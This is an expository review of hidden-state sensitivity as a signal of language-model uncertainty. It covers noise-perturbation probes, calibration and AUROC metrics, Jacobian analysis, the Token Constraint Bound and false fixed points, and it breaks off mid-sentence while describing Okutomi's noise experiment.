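# Hidden-state sensitivity as a measure of language-model uncertainty

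## What is measured, and what uncertainty means here

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. To do this, it computes vectors, or long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Hidden-state sensitivity is how far one of these vectors moves when the input changes slightly, usually divided by the size of the input change. Researchers measure it because they suspect that answers are less trustworthy when the vector moves a lot. The measurement requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers do not give, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

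A warning signal of this kind would be useful because even the strongest models often answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge named AA-Omniscience. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Only one model had higher accuracy than Astra, but when Astra lacked the right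 answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, about 4%.

### One question on its way through a model

One example is the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", with an instruction to answer only Yes or No. The correct answer is No, since the capital is Canberra.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a vector for each, called the input embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer combines information from that token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that researchers often probe, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a twenty-token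 question produces 640 hidden states.

The model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. After the last layer, a final matrix turns this vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If "No" has a logit of 4.0, "Yes" has 2.0 and every other token has a far lower logit, softmax gives "No" a probability of 0.88 and "Yes" 0.12. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model answers "No".

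If the two logits had been swapped, the model would have answered Yes, also with a probability of 0.88. The answer would have been confidently wrong, but the distribution would have had the same shape.

### Running the input twice

A sensitivity probe adds another run. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, uses one on factual items much like the Sydney question. He runs the model on the clean input and records a hidden state. Then he adds a little random noise to every number in the input embeddings, runs the model again and records the same hidden state. The sensitivity at layer $\ell$ is the ratio of the two distances:

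$$S_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{noisy}} - h_\ell^{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert e^{\text{noisy}} - e^{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, by default at the final token, and $e$ is the whole sequence of input embeddings, so the ratio divides the movement of a single vector by the size of the noise across all tokens. Okutomi draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, averages the ratio over 40 draws per item, and repeats the measurement at four depths in each model. A ratio of 10 means the hidden state moved ten times as far as the embeddings. The ratio is not a probability, and there is no threshold above which it is too high. For very small noise, it approximates a property of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the embeddings.

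This procedure requires no training and no list of correct answers. The researcher uses the correct answers only afterwards, to check whether the items with large movement are also the ones the model got wrong.

Other probes also compare two runs but differ in, among other things, what they change between the runs, and this affects what the resulting numbers mean. Noise on the embeddings is easy to control and can be made very small, but the noisy input corresponds to no text that a person could type. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, change the question's wording, format, surrounding context or language. Every variant is then a real question, but the change is much larger, its size is hard to state, and it takes some work to make sure that the correct answer stays the same. A researcher can also leave the input alone and perturb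 a hidden state partway through the model, which affects only the later layers.

The next choice is what to measure. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, add noise to the embeddings, as Okutomi does, but measure its effect on the output. They take a response the model has already written and compute how much each token's log-probability varies across draws of noise. Since a token's probability depends only on the text before it, one noisy pass over the whole response gives the probability of every token. This measure ignores internal changes that don't affect the next token's probability, whereas a hidden-state measure includes them. The crudest option, recording only whether the final answer flips, would miss a fall in the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.55 in the Sydney example.

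The measurement also depends on the layer and token chosen. Shi and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins, and average over the final quarter of the layers. This captures nearly everything relevant to a one-word answer, but it misses everything the model writes during a page of reasoning, which is why Wen and colleagues score each written token separately.

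Two other methods also estimate uncertainty from hidden states and are easily confused with sensitivity. One is the trained probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a logistic regression on one hidden state from one ordinary run to predict whether repeated answers to the same question would disagree. The paper tries hidden states from the last token of the question and from the end of the answer, at every layer. Its classifier depends on where the hidden state lies, whereas a sensitivity probe measures how far the hidden state moves in response to noise. There is no obvious reason why the two should agree, because a hidden state could lie in a region where errors are common and still hardly respond to noise.

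The other neighbouring approach measures change between layers within a single run. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) track what each layer's multi-layer perceptron adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They describe the resulting path with eleven geometric features, such as whether successive additions point the same way and how directly the sum approaches its endpoint, and train a classifier to predict errors from these features. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues also model how hidden states change during generation, without drawing repeated answers. Neither method changes the input, although the words "dynamics" and "trajectory" may suggest a perturbation. For the Sydney question, Eusebi and colleagues would compare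 layer 12 with layer 13 in the same run, whereas a sensitivity probe would compare layer 12 across two runs.

### Four meanings of uncertainty

The literature uses "uncertainty" for several things that need not occur together.

The most literal kind of uncertainty is a spread-out output distribution, in which many next tokens share the probability. This is a property of the model's output, and it can have trivial causes. In a puzzle about football positions that Wen and colleagues present, the model began its closing sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, while "After" had 0.222 and "Now" had 0.173. All three openings led to the same conclusion about who was playing where, so the spread concerned phrasing.

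*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) follows the usual terminology and calls uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. It calls the variability that belongs to the task or the data aleatoric uncertainty. More training or a search engine can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model has never processed a reliable text about Australia's government, its uncertainty about Sydney is epistemic.

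Ambiguity is a property of the question. "Is it the capital?" can't be answered without knowing what "it" refers to, however much one knows about capitals, so the sensible response is to ask. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from missing knowledge and from questions with several valid answers. Each of its 539 sets of matched questions contains a version with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that lacks essential context.

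When several answers were valid, uncertainty scores taken from the output rose even for correct responses. For token probability, if $N$ answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each receives $1/N$ and has a negative log-probability of $\log N$, however well the model has learned them all. When the question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They answered one reading of it, with uncertainty scores below those of plainly wrong answers. The output distribution can therefore be wide even when the model has all the facts, and narrow even when the question has no definite answer.

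Users usually want to know the chance of error, meaning how often answers like this one turn out to be wrong. That chance depends on the world as well as on the model, and researchers can only estimate it by checking answers against the truth. Hidden-state sensitivity is a response to a disturbance. It is not, by definition, any of these four quantities, and experiments have to test whether it tracks one of them.

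### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

Sensitivity misses errors that a model has learned as firmly as other models learn the fact, because it relies on the idea that knowledge should be robust and guesses should be fragile. For example, a model whose training text constantly presents Sydney as Australia's most important city may answer Yes under every small perturbation. Okutomi uses the term "false fixed points" for answers that are locally stable, internally coherent and confidently wrong. Comparing repeated answers misses such errors too, since a model that gives the identical wrong response every time shows no disagreement. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) mentions this case as the reason for one of the newer methods.

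A correct answer can also be sensitive to noise. Suppose the logits for the Sydney question are 2.1 for "No" and 2.0 for "Yes", so the model answers No with a probability of about 0.52. Slight noise may flip this answer even though it is right. In longer reasoning, Wen and colleagues find "fragile correct steps", which are right in one response but can go wrong when the model generates that part again. For the question about the English Civil War, a model may switch between Royalists and Parliamentarians from one run to the next without making a mistake.

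It also matters what is being called stable, because an answer can stay the same while the hidden states behind it change considerably. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model answered correctly both when the picture showed the object from far away and when the question was reworded. In the distant view, the score for how well its preference for that answer held up was 1.00, the maximum, but the score for the stability of the internal support was only 0.44, compared with 0.96 for the rewording.

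### Confidence signals from the output

Hidden-state sensitivity has to compete with signals that need no hidden states at all. Three of them come directly from the next-token distribution. Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the token it produced, 0.88 in the first version of the Sydney example. For longer answers researchers multiply the token probabilities together, and, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain, they often correct the product for length. Token entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

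$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.37 in the example. It would be 0 if "No" had all the probability and 0.69 if "Yes" and "No" had half each. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores, here 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses a similar margin, between the log-scores of the top two options, to predict which exam answers are correct. When only two tokens have any real chance, each of these three numbers determines the other two, apart from which token leads, so they rank answers identically. When more tokens have a real chance, the three can rank answers differently.

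The other signals require the model to write more. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model gives when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Self-consistency is the share of answers that agree when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness. In an example from Kossen and colleagues, a model that has learned the capital of France answers Paris each time, while one that hasn't may answer Naples, Rome and Berlin.

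Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the repeated answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers say No and three say Yes, the score is 0.61, and if all ten agree, it is 0.

### Scoring a signal against the truth

A signal is calibrated if the confidence it states matches the share of answers that prove correct: of all answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Calibration error, in its usual form, sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with larger bins counting for more:

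$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bins. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Some researchers instead sum the squared differences over all the answer options, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

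AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank correct answers as more uncertain than errors.

Four invented answers show how far these measures can diverge:

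| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | Correct |
| B | 0.98 | Correct |
| C | 0.97 | Wrong |
| D | 0.96 | Wrong |

Both errors have lower confidence than both correct answers, so all four pairings of an error with a correct answer are ranked correctly and AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.975 and only half the answers are right, so the calibration error with all four in one bin is 0.475. The Brier score is 0.47. A user who relied on the stated 96% for answer D would be badly misled. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 0.975 would avoid both errors, but finding that threshold requires answers already checked for correctness.

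If all four confidences are replaced with 0.5, the calibration error drops to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.25, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the confidences no longer differ. Eusebi and colleagues make the same point about constant scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) adds that any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences does not change AUROC.

Hidden-state sensitivity is a ratio of distances rather than an estimate of how often the model is right, so its calibration can be measured only after it is converted into a probability, which requires a set of answers with known outcomes. AUROC is the natural first test because it measures how well the ratio ranks answers, which doesn't require this conversion.

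## What the mathematics says about movement and uncertainty

For very small noise, a model behaves almost like a linear function, which makes it possible to work out what the sensitivity ratio measures. Let $\delta$ be the noise on the input embeddings $e$, and $h(e)$ the hidden state at one layer and token. To first order,

$$h(e+\delta) - h(e) \approx J\delta$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. A prompt of $T$ tokens with embeddings of $D$ numbers each has $TD$ input numbers, so $J$ has $TD$ columns, and one row for each number in the hidden state. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the noise. It therefore suits tiny random noise better than a reworded question, which can move the embeddings a long way.

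Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has no preferred direction. On average, each entry of $J$ contributes $\sigma^2$ times its own square to the squared displacement, because the cross terms between independent noise values cancel. The expected squared displacement is therefore $\sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\lVert J \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The expected squared length of the noise is $\sigma^2 TD$. Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

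$$S \approx \frac{\lVert J \rVert_F}{\sqrt{TD}}$$

The noise level $\sigma$ cancels out of the ratio, so a researcher can check the linear approximation by halving $\sigma$. If the ratio changes, the noise was too large.

Llama-3.1-8B embeds each token as 4,096 numbers, so for a twenty-token prompt $TD$ is 81,920 and its square root is about 286. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then has a length of about 2.86, which varies by only about a quarter of a percent between draws. If the ratio varies much more than that, the cause is the direction of the noise.

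Since the ratio averages over directions, it can be low even when the model is very sensitive to one of them. Suppose the hidden state responds to only one direction in the input space and moves 100 units for every unit of change in that direction. The ratio would be about 100/286, or 0.35, which would suggest strong damping. The spectral norm of $J$, which measures the largest amplification in any direction, would be 100. A change of wording might align with that direction, which random noise almost never does.

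### Prompt length, scale and normalisation

The formula also shows how the ratio depends on the length of the prompt. Let $J_t$ be the columns of the Jacobian that belong to token $t$. Then

$$S^2 \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert J_t \rVert_F^2}{D}$$

so the squared ratio is an average over the tokens of the prompt. Suppose someone puts twenty tokens of polite preamble before a twenty-token question about Sydney, and the preamble hardly affects the final hidden state. The sum stays the same while $T$ doubles, and the ratio falls by 29%, although the answer is no more reliable than before. If the new tokens influenced the final state as strongly as the old ones, the ratio would not change at all. Most real prompts probably fall somewhere in between, so no single correction factor works for all of them. A researcher can instead compare prompts of equal length or add noise only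 to the tokens that the prompts share. This matters for any comparison between prompt styles, such as Okutomi's between a standard and a self-critical instruction.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If a developer multiplied the final hidden state by ten and divided the output matrix by ten, every probability would stay the same, but the ratio at the final layer would be ten times as large. Two models can therefore have very different ratios even if their answers respond to noise in the same way. Scale also affects comparisons between layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and changes the length of the hidden state. A displacement of 5 is large for a state of length 10 but negligible for one of length 1,000. Dividing the displacement by the length of the clean hidden state removes this dependence on scale, but the result then measures relative movement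 instead of absolute movement.

Normalisation inside the model complicates matters further. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which rescales a copy of the residual stream before each attention or multi-layer perceptron block reads it. RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by its root-mean-square size, $\text{RMS}(x) = \lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, and then multiplies each number by a learned gain. Without the gain, a small change $\delta x$ in the input produces the output change

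$$\frac{1}{\text{RMS}(x)}\left(\delta x - \frac{x^\top \delta x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x\right)$$

RMSNorm removes the part of the noise that points along the state $x$, since rescaling undoes any change in length. It divides the rest by the state's root-mean-square size, so noise of length 1 at right angles to $x$ keeps its length if that size is 1 and shrinks to 0.1 if it is 10. A large state therefore weakens each layer's reaction to the noise. The original noise stays in the residual stream, because RMSNorm acts only on the copy that the layer reads.

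At the input, the same division can make noise larger. If the numbers in an embedding have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, noise of 0.01 is half as large as the signal, and the first RMSNorm multiplies both by about 50. This is one way to get a ratio far above 1. The same noise level can also be tiny relative to one model's embeddings and substantial relative to another's.

Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states moved less than Llama-3.1-8B's under the same noise, even though Qwen's attention and perceptron output matrices have larger spectral norms, which would normally suggest more amplification. Okutomi hypothesises that RMSNorm dilutes the noise in Qwen because its hidden states are much longer at every depth. If he is right, Qwen's low ratio is a property of the whole model and has no bearing on whether a particular answer is correct.

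He also describes how a model of this kind could appear more stable than it is. Large internal values can make the softmax in an attention layer give nearly all its weight to one token. Most small changes then have almost no effect, but a rare change that shifts the weight to a different token can change everything downstream. An average over a few dozen random draws could easily miss such a change.

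### From the hidden state to the next token

The hidden state affects the next token only through the output matrix and softmax, and for this final step the Jacobian has an exact formula. Let $h$ now be the final hidden state after normalisation, and $w_i$ the row of the output matrix for token $i$, called its output embedding. The logit of token $i$ is $z_i = w_i^\top h$, and its probability after softmax is $o_i$. The derivatives of softmax are

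$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial z_i} = o_i(1-o_i), \qquad \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial z_j} = -o_i o_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

Raising a token's own logit increases its probability, and raising any other logit reduces it. Since $z_j$ changes with $h$ at the rate $w_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial h} = o_i w_i - o_i \sum_j o_j w_j = o_i\,(w_i - \mu), \qquad \mu = \sum_j o_j w_j$$

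Here $\mu$ is the mean output embedding, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding up the squared lengths of these rows gives the squared Frobenius norm of the output Jacobian:

$$\lVert J_{\text{out}} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\, \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn this norm into a safety margin. To first order, the change in the probability vector is at most $\lVert J_{\text{out}} \rVert_F$ times the movement of the hidden state. If the change must stay below a tolerance $\epsilon$, it is enough for the hidden state to move less than

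$$\text{TCB} = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert J_{\text{out}} \rVert_F}$$

A higher Token Constraint Bound means a more stable prediction. Calculating it takes one ordinary run of the model and no added noise, because the probabilities and the output matrix determine the result.

Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 in all their experiments. This is a very loose tolerance, because the distance between two probability vectors is at most $\sqrt{2}$, and a first-order approximation can't guarantee much over so large a change. The values are useful for their intended purpose of comparing predictions, but not as literal safe distances. The bound also limits how far the probabilities shift, which differs from the distance to a changed prediction.

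The formula becomes very simple when only two tokens have any real chance. Let their probabilities be $p$ and $1-p$, and let $r$ be the distance between their output embeddings. The mean lies on the line between the two embeddings, at a distance of $(1-p)r$ from the first and $pr$ from the second. Each token then contributes $p^2(1-p)^2r^2$ to the sum, so

$$\lVert J_{\text{out}} \rVert_F = \sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,r$$

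With $r = 1$, the norm is 0.354 at $p = 0.5$, 0.127 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.014 at $p = 0.99$. By this measure, a prediction with 99% probability is therefore about 25 times as stable as an even split.

In the Sydney example, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the norm is about $0.15r$ whether the model answers No or wrongly answers Yes. Across a set of yes-or-no questions, $r$ is constant, so the bound ranks the answers exactly as token probability does. The bound can add information only when the competing tokens differ from question to question, because some pairs of output embeddings are further apart than others.

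To test the role of this geometry, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation in which they moved the output embeddings of ten competing tokens closer together or further apart while holding the probabilities fixed. The bound changed in the predicted order for 90% of prompts. The formula already implies most of this result, so the simulation is mainly a check on the mathematics.

In the two-token case, only the part of the hidden state's displacement along the line between the two output embeddings affects the probabilities. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement typically has a component of about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given line. The hidden state can therefore move a long way and barely change the probabilities, while a much shorter movement along that line can change them more.

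#### When a flat distribution counts as stable

The bound also treats some very uncertain predictions as stable. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ tokens whose output embeddings all lie at distance $r$ from each other. The norm is then

$$\lVert J_{\text{out}} \rVert_F = r\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{2N^2}}$$

For large $N$, this is about $0.71r/\sqrt{N}$, so the bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The following values use $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$:

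| Next-token distribution | Token entropy | Jacobian norm | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.354 | 2.8 |
| Two tokens, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.127 | 7.9 |
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 71 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 2.30 | 0.212 | 4.7 |
| 100 equally likely tokens | 4.61 | 0.070 | 14 |
| 2,550 equally likely tokens | 7.84 | 0.014 | 71 |

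A model that gives 2,550 tokens equal probability gets the same score as one that gives a single token 99%, because each probability in the flat distribution is tiny and can change only by a tiny amount. But since the tokens are tied, even the smallest movement of the hidden state can change which one leads. Liu and colleagues describe the bound as how far the hidden state can move before the model's leading prediction changes significantly, which is misleading for flat distributions.

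Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show both effects. They measure how flat a distribution is by its effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and $N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally. Over 309 diverse prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with effective vocabulary size and −0.40 with the logit margin, so more undecided predictions tended to count as more stable. Over 360 prompts that they had modified to produce confident predictions, the correlation was only 0.08 with effective vocabulary size and 0.62 with the logit margin.

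The two-token formula suggests the second result, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks almost exponentially as the logit margin grows once one token dominates. Liu and colleagues derive the same behaviour from an approximation that drops the leading token's term from the sum as negligible. In the two-token case, that term is exactly as large as the competitor's, so their approximation of the norm is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This does not affect the exponential trend.

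The bound is high both when one token dominates and when the distribution is flat, and it is low in between, so it can't measure uncertainty on its own. A user would also have to know which case produced a high value.

A high value with a dominant token does not imply a correct answer. In one arithmetic problem that Liu and colleagues studied, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, works on 12 trees and makes $60, and the model has to find the average number of branches per tree, which is 20. With a suitable set of worked examples, the model was right every time and the bound was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week reduced accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. When they also removed the worked examples and told the model to break the problem down algebraically, accuracy stayed at zero and the bound reached 49,450. The logit margin was then 11.29.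 The two-token formula with $r = 1$ gives about 57,000 for that margin, so the margin accounts for nearly all of the bound. This is a single problem, but it shows that a model can be very confident in a wrong answer.

The bound may still be useful for its intended purpose. Liu and colleagues compared prompts chosen for both accuracy and a high bound with prompts chosen by the probability of the target answer. Average accuracy was nearly the same (0.72 and 0.70), but the worst accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 0.65 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. This is evidence about robustness to changes in the prompt, and the selection used the correct answers.

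### Why instability might predict error

Treating movement as a warning sign assumes that a model's guesses are more fragile than its knowledge. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen: when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, small random changes make its internal representations drift apart from layer to layer, until the result is a wrong answer.

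In Wang and colleagues' analysis, randomly sampling the next token also disturbs the next hidden state. The resulting variance depends on the squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian, this time with respect to the embedding of the chosen token. The disturbance occurs even when the model has the relevant knowledge, because there are usually several ways to phrase an answer. They argue that this noise can hide the effect of missing knowledge within a single response. They tried measuring how much the hidden state varies across neighbouring layers of one response, but this separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.57. Their final method instead compares hidden states from ten sampled answers.

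Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, put the link between instability and error into a formal bound. They represent each answer as a vector. Let $u^*$ be the vector for the correct answer, $u$ the one for the answer the model happened to give, and $\bar{u}$ the average over all the answers it might have given. The triangle inequality says that

$$\lVert u^* - u \rVert \le \lVert u^* - \bar{u} \rVert + \lVert u - \bar{u} \rVert$$

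The first term on the right is a bias, the distance between the truth and the model's average answer. Zeng and colleagues call it data-driven and attribute it to flawed or missing knowledge from training. They call the second term, the deviation of this answer from the average, reasoning-driven.

The Jacobian enters through the deviation. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each step can enlarge a disturbance left by the steps before it. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of step $t$, the effect of $n$ steps is the product of the $n$ Jacobians. Zeng and colleagues assume that some number $\beta \ge 0$ limits its growth:

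$$\lVert J_n \cdots J_2 J_1 \rVert \le e^{\beta n}$$

Their bound on the deviation then contains the factor $e^{\beta n} - 1$, multiplied by constants and by a term that shrinks as the number of sampled answers increases. If each step enlarges a disturbance by 5%, a hundred steps enlarge it about 130 times; at 10% per step, they enlarge it nearly 14,000 times. Long chains of reasoning would therefore be especially vulnerable to disturbances.

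The proof also needs three more general assumptions. The answer vectors must have finite variance. Small edits to an answer must move its vector by at most a fixed multiple of the number of edits. And the average answer must change smoothly when the model's internal states change slightly, so that a Jacobian describes its response well. The second assumption fits factual questions poorly. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" is a small edit, so the vectors for the right and wrong answers may lie close together, and the distance between them may be a poor measure of how serious the mistake is.

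Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is only an upper limit, so strong amplification allows a large deviation but does not imply one. A model that samples its words can also give different answers when nothing amplifies disturbances. In that case, however, $\beta$ can be 0 and the deviation term vanishes, which would mean that every answer equals the average.

The product of Jacobians is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Zeng and colleagues use a simpler score:

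$$\det(K) + \log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$$

The matrix $K$ is computed from the hidden states of ten sampled answers, and its determinant is taken as a sign of how well the model's representations cover the task. The second term measures the largest amplification in one step. The third penalises a large $\kappa$, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The score reached an AUROC of 0.82 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.85 on RAGTruth, which tests answers based on supplied documents. It outperformed the 11 other detectors in the comparison on both.

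These results are good evidence that the combined score detects errors, but they do not isolate the effect of amplification. The signs in the formula are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Better coverage of the task should reduce the risk of error, and greater amplification should increase it, but both raise the score.

The label "reasoning-driven" is another difficulty. Zeng and colleagues attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors on an instruction-following benchmark to faulty logic and the rest to factual inaccuracies. This sorts errors by the kind of mistake, but the inequality separates them by whether the mistake would recur. If a model makes the same logical mistake on every attempt, the whole error belongs to the bias term and the deviation is zero.

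### Why a stable system can settle on a wrong value

Okutomi argues the opposite using a model from control theory, in which a system estimates a changing quantity, takes a noisy measurement at each step and corrects the estimate by part of the difference between the two. The correction rule determines a matrix $\Phi$, which converts the error at one step into the error at the next. If every eigenvalue of $\Phi$ has an absolute value below 1, disturbances die out and the error stays bounded. He points out that such a system can be stable and still settle around the wrong state.

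His equations need one addition to produce this result. The noise in them averages to zero, and he acknowledges that they leave out the possibility of a mistaken model, so on average the error would shrink to nothing. A wrong resting value requires a constant error $b$ somewhere in the loop:

$$\text{error}_{t+1} = \Phi\,\text{error}_t + b$$

The error then settles at $(I-\Phi)^{-1}b$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

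Suppose a room is at 20 degrees, a thermometer always reads 22, and a controller moves its temperature estimate halfway to the reading at each step. Starting from 20, the estimate goes to 21, then 21.5, then 21.75, and approaches 22. If a disturbance raises it to 30, it falls to 26, 24 and 23, and again approaches 22. The estimate is stable but wrong by two degrees. A controller that moves nine tenths of the way at each step recovers much faster but approaches the same wrong value, because the correction rule affects only the speed of recovery and the error comes from the thermometer.

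Suppose instead that the thermometer is accurate, but at every step the controller corrects half the difference between its estimate and the reading, then adds one degree. The estimate settles at 22, two degrees too high. If the controller corrects only a tenth of the difference, the estimate recovers more slowly from disturbances and settles at 30, ten degrees too high. Weaker stability goes with a larger error in this case, as the argument from instability implies. In linear feedback, then, whether the two go together depends on where the constant error comes from.

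Some neural networks literally have wrong resting values. A hierarchical reasoning model repeatedly updates one internal state until it reaches an answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines a problem for which such a model has two attractors, one correct and one false, that each pull in nearby states. The model reaches the right output in one or two steps if its state starts closer to the correct attractor, but a state that starts closer to the false one stays there for a long and variable time, sometimes forever.

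*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) examines 239 incorrect states in which a recursive Sudoku model had almost stopped changing. The tests included an estimate of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue at each state and 16 random perturbations at each of several noise levels. Wrong answers could survive substantial perturbations, and the paper advises against using robustness as a substitute for correctness. Unlike the Sudoku model, an ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once and has no internal state that it updates until it settles. For such a model, "false fixed point" is an analogy, as Okutomi recognises when he says that his linear model does not describe how a transformer computes.

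In both arguments, an error can come from bias, deviation or both. They differ on whether the answer the model keeps returning to is usually correct. If it is, most errors are departures from it, and instability is a good warning of error. But when a model has firmly learned a falsehood, the error is almost entirely bias, so instability gives no warning of it. Wang and colleagues accept that such errors occur. Instability could still be a useful warning if bias and deviation tended to rise together, for example because a model that knows little about a subject is both inaccurate and easily moved. Neither the bound nor the feedback model establishes that they do.

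A simple calculation shows how much depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a share $q$ of all errors are unstable guesses that move more than any correct answer, and the rest are learned falsehoods that move exactly as correct answers do. The guesses always rank above correct answers, and the falsehoods do so half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC} = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

The AUROC is 0.75 if half the errors are guesses and 0.55 if one in ten is. The same probe could therefore look useful on one set of questions and nearly worthless on another. Confident errors are the hardest test because selecting errors with high token probability probably removes many of the guesses and leaves a larger share of learned falsehoods.

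## Random noise on the input: are confident errors more fragile?

If confident errors come from fragile computation, noise on the input should move the hidden state further when an answer is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. Okutomi tested this prediction on three open models and found no clear difference. The strength of this evidence depends on whose errors he used to form the groups and on whether random noise can reveal fragility at all.

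### The questions and the measurement

The test set contains 532 short yes-or-no factual questions. They cover 11 domains, including medical epidemiology, social statistics, travel geography and technical standards, with 35 to 64 questions each. Okutomi fixed the list before collecting any answers, assigned the correct answers without using any model's output, and left out questions whose truth conditions were missing or ambiguous.

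Okutomi collected answers under three instructions. The first forces a Yes or No. The second allows abstention when a question is too vague to answer responsibly. The third, the self-critical instruction, also allows abstention and tells the model to check for uncertainty before it commits. With each answer, the model states the probability that it is correct. Okutomi counts an answer as confidently wrong if the model gives a wrong answer under the forced instruction and states a probability of at least 0.8. This is verbal confidence, so some of these answers may have had token probabilities much closer to an even split.

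The noise experiment uses the ratio $S_\ell$ from the Sydney example, the movement of the final token's hidden state divided by the size of the noise, with a noise level of 0.01 and 40 draws for each question. Okutomi computed it at four depths in Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. He then averaged the final-layer values within each group and expressed the difference as a fraction:

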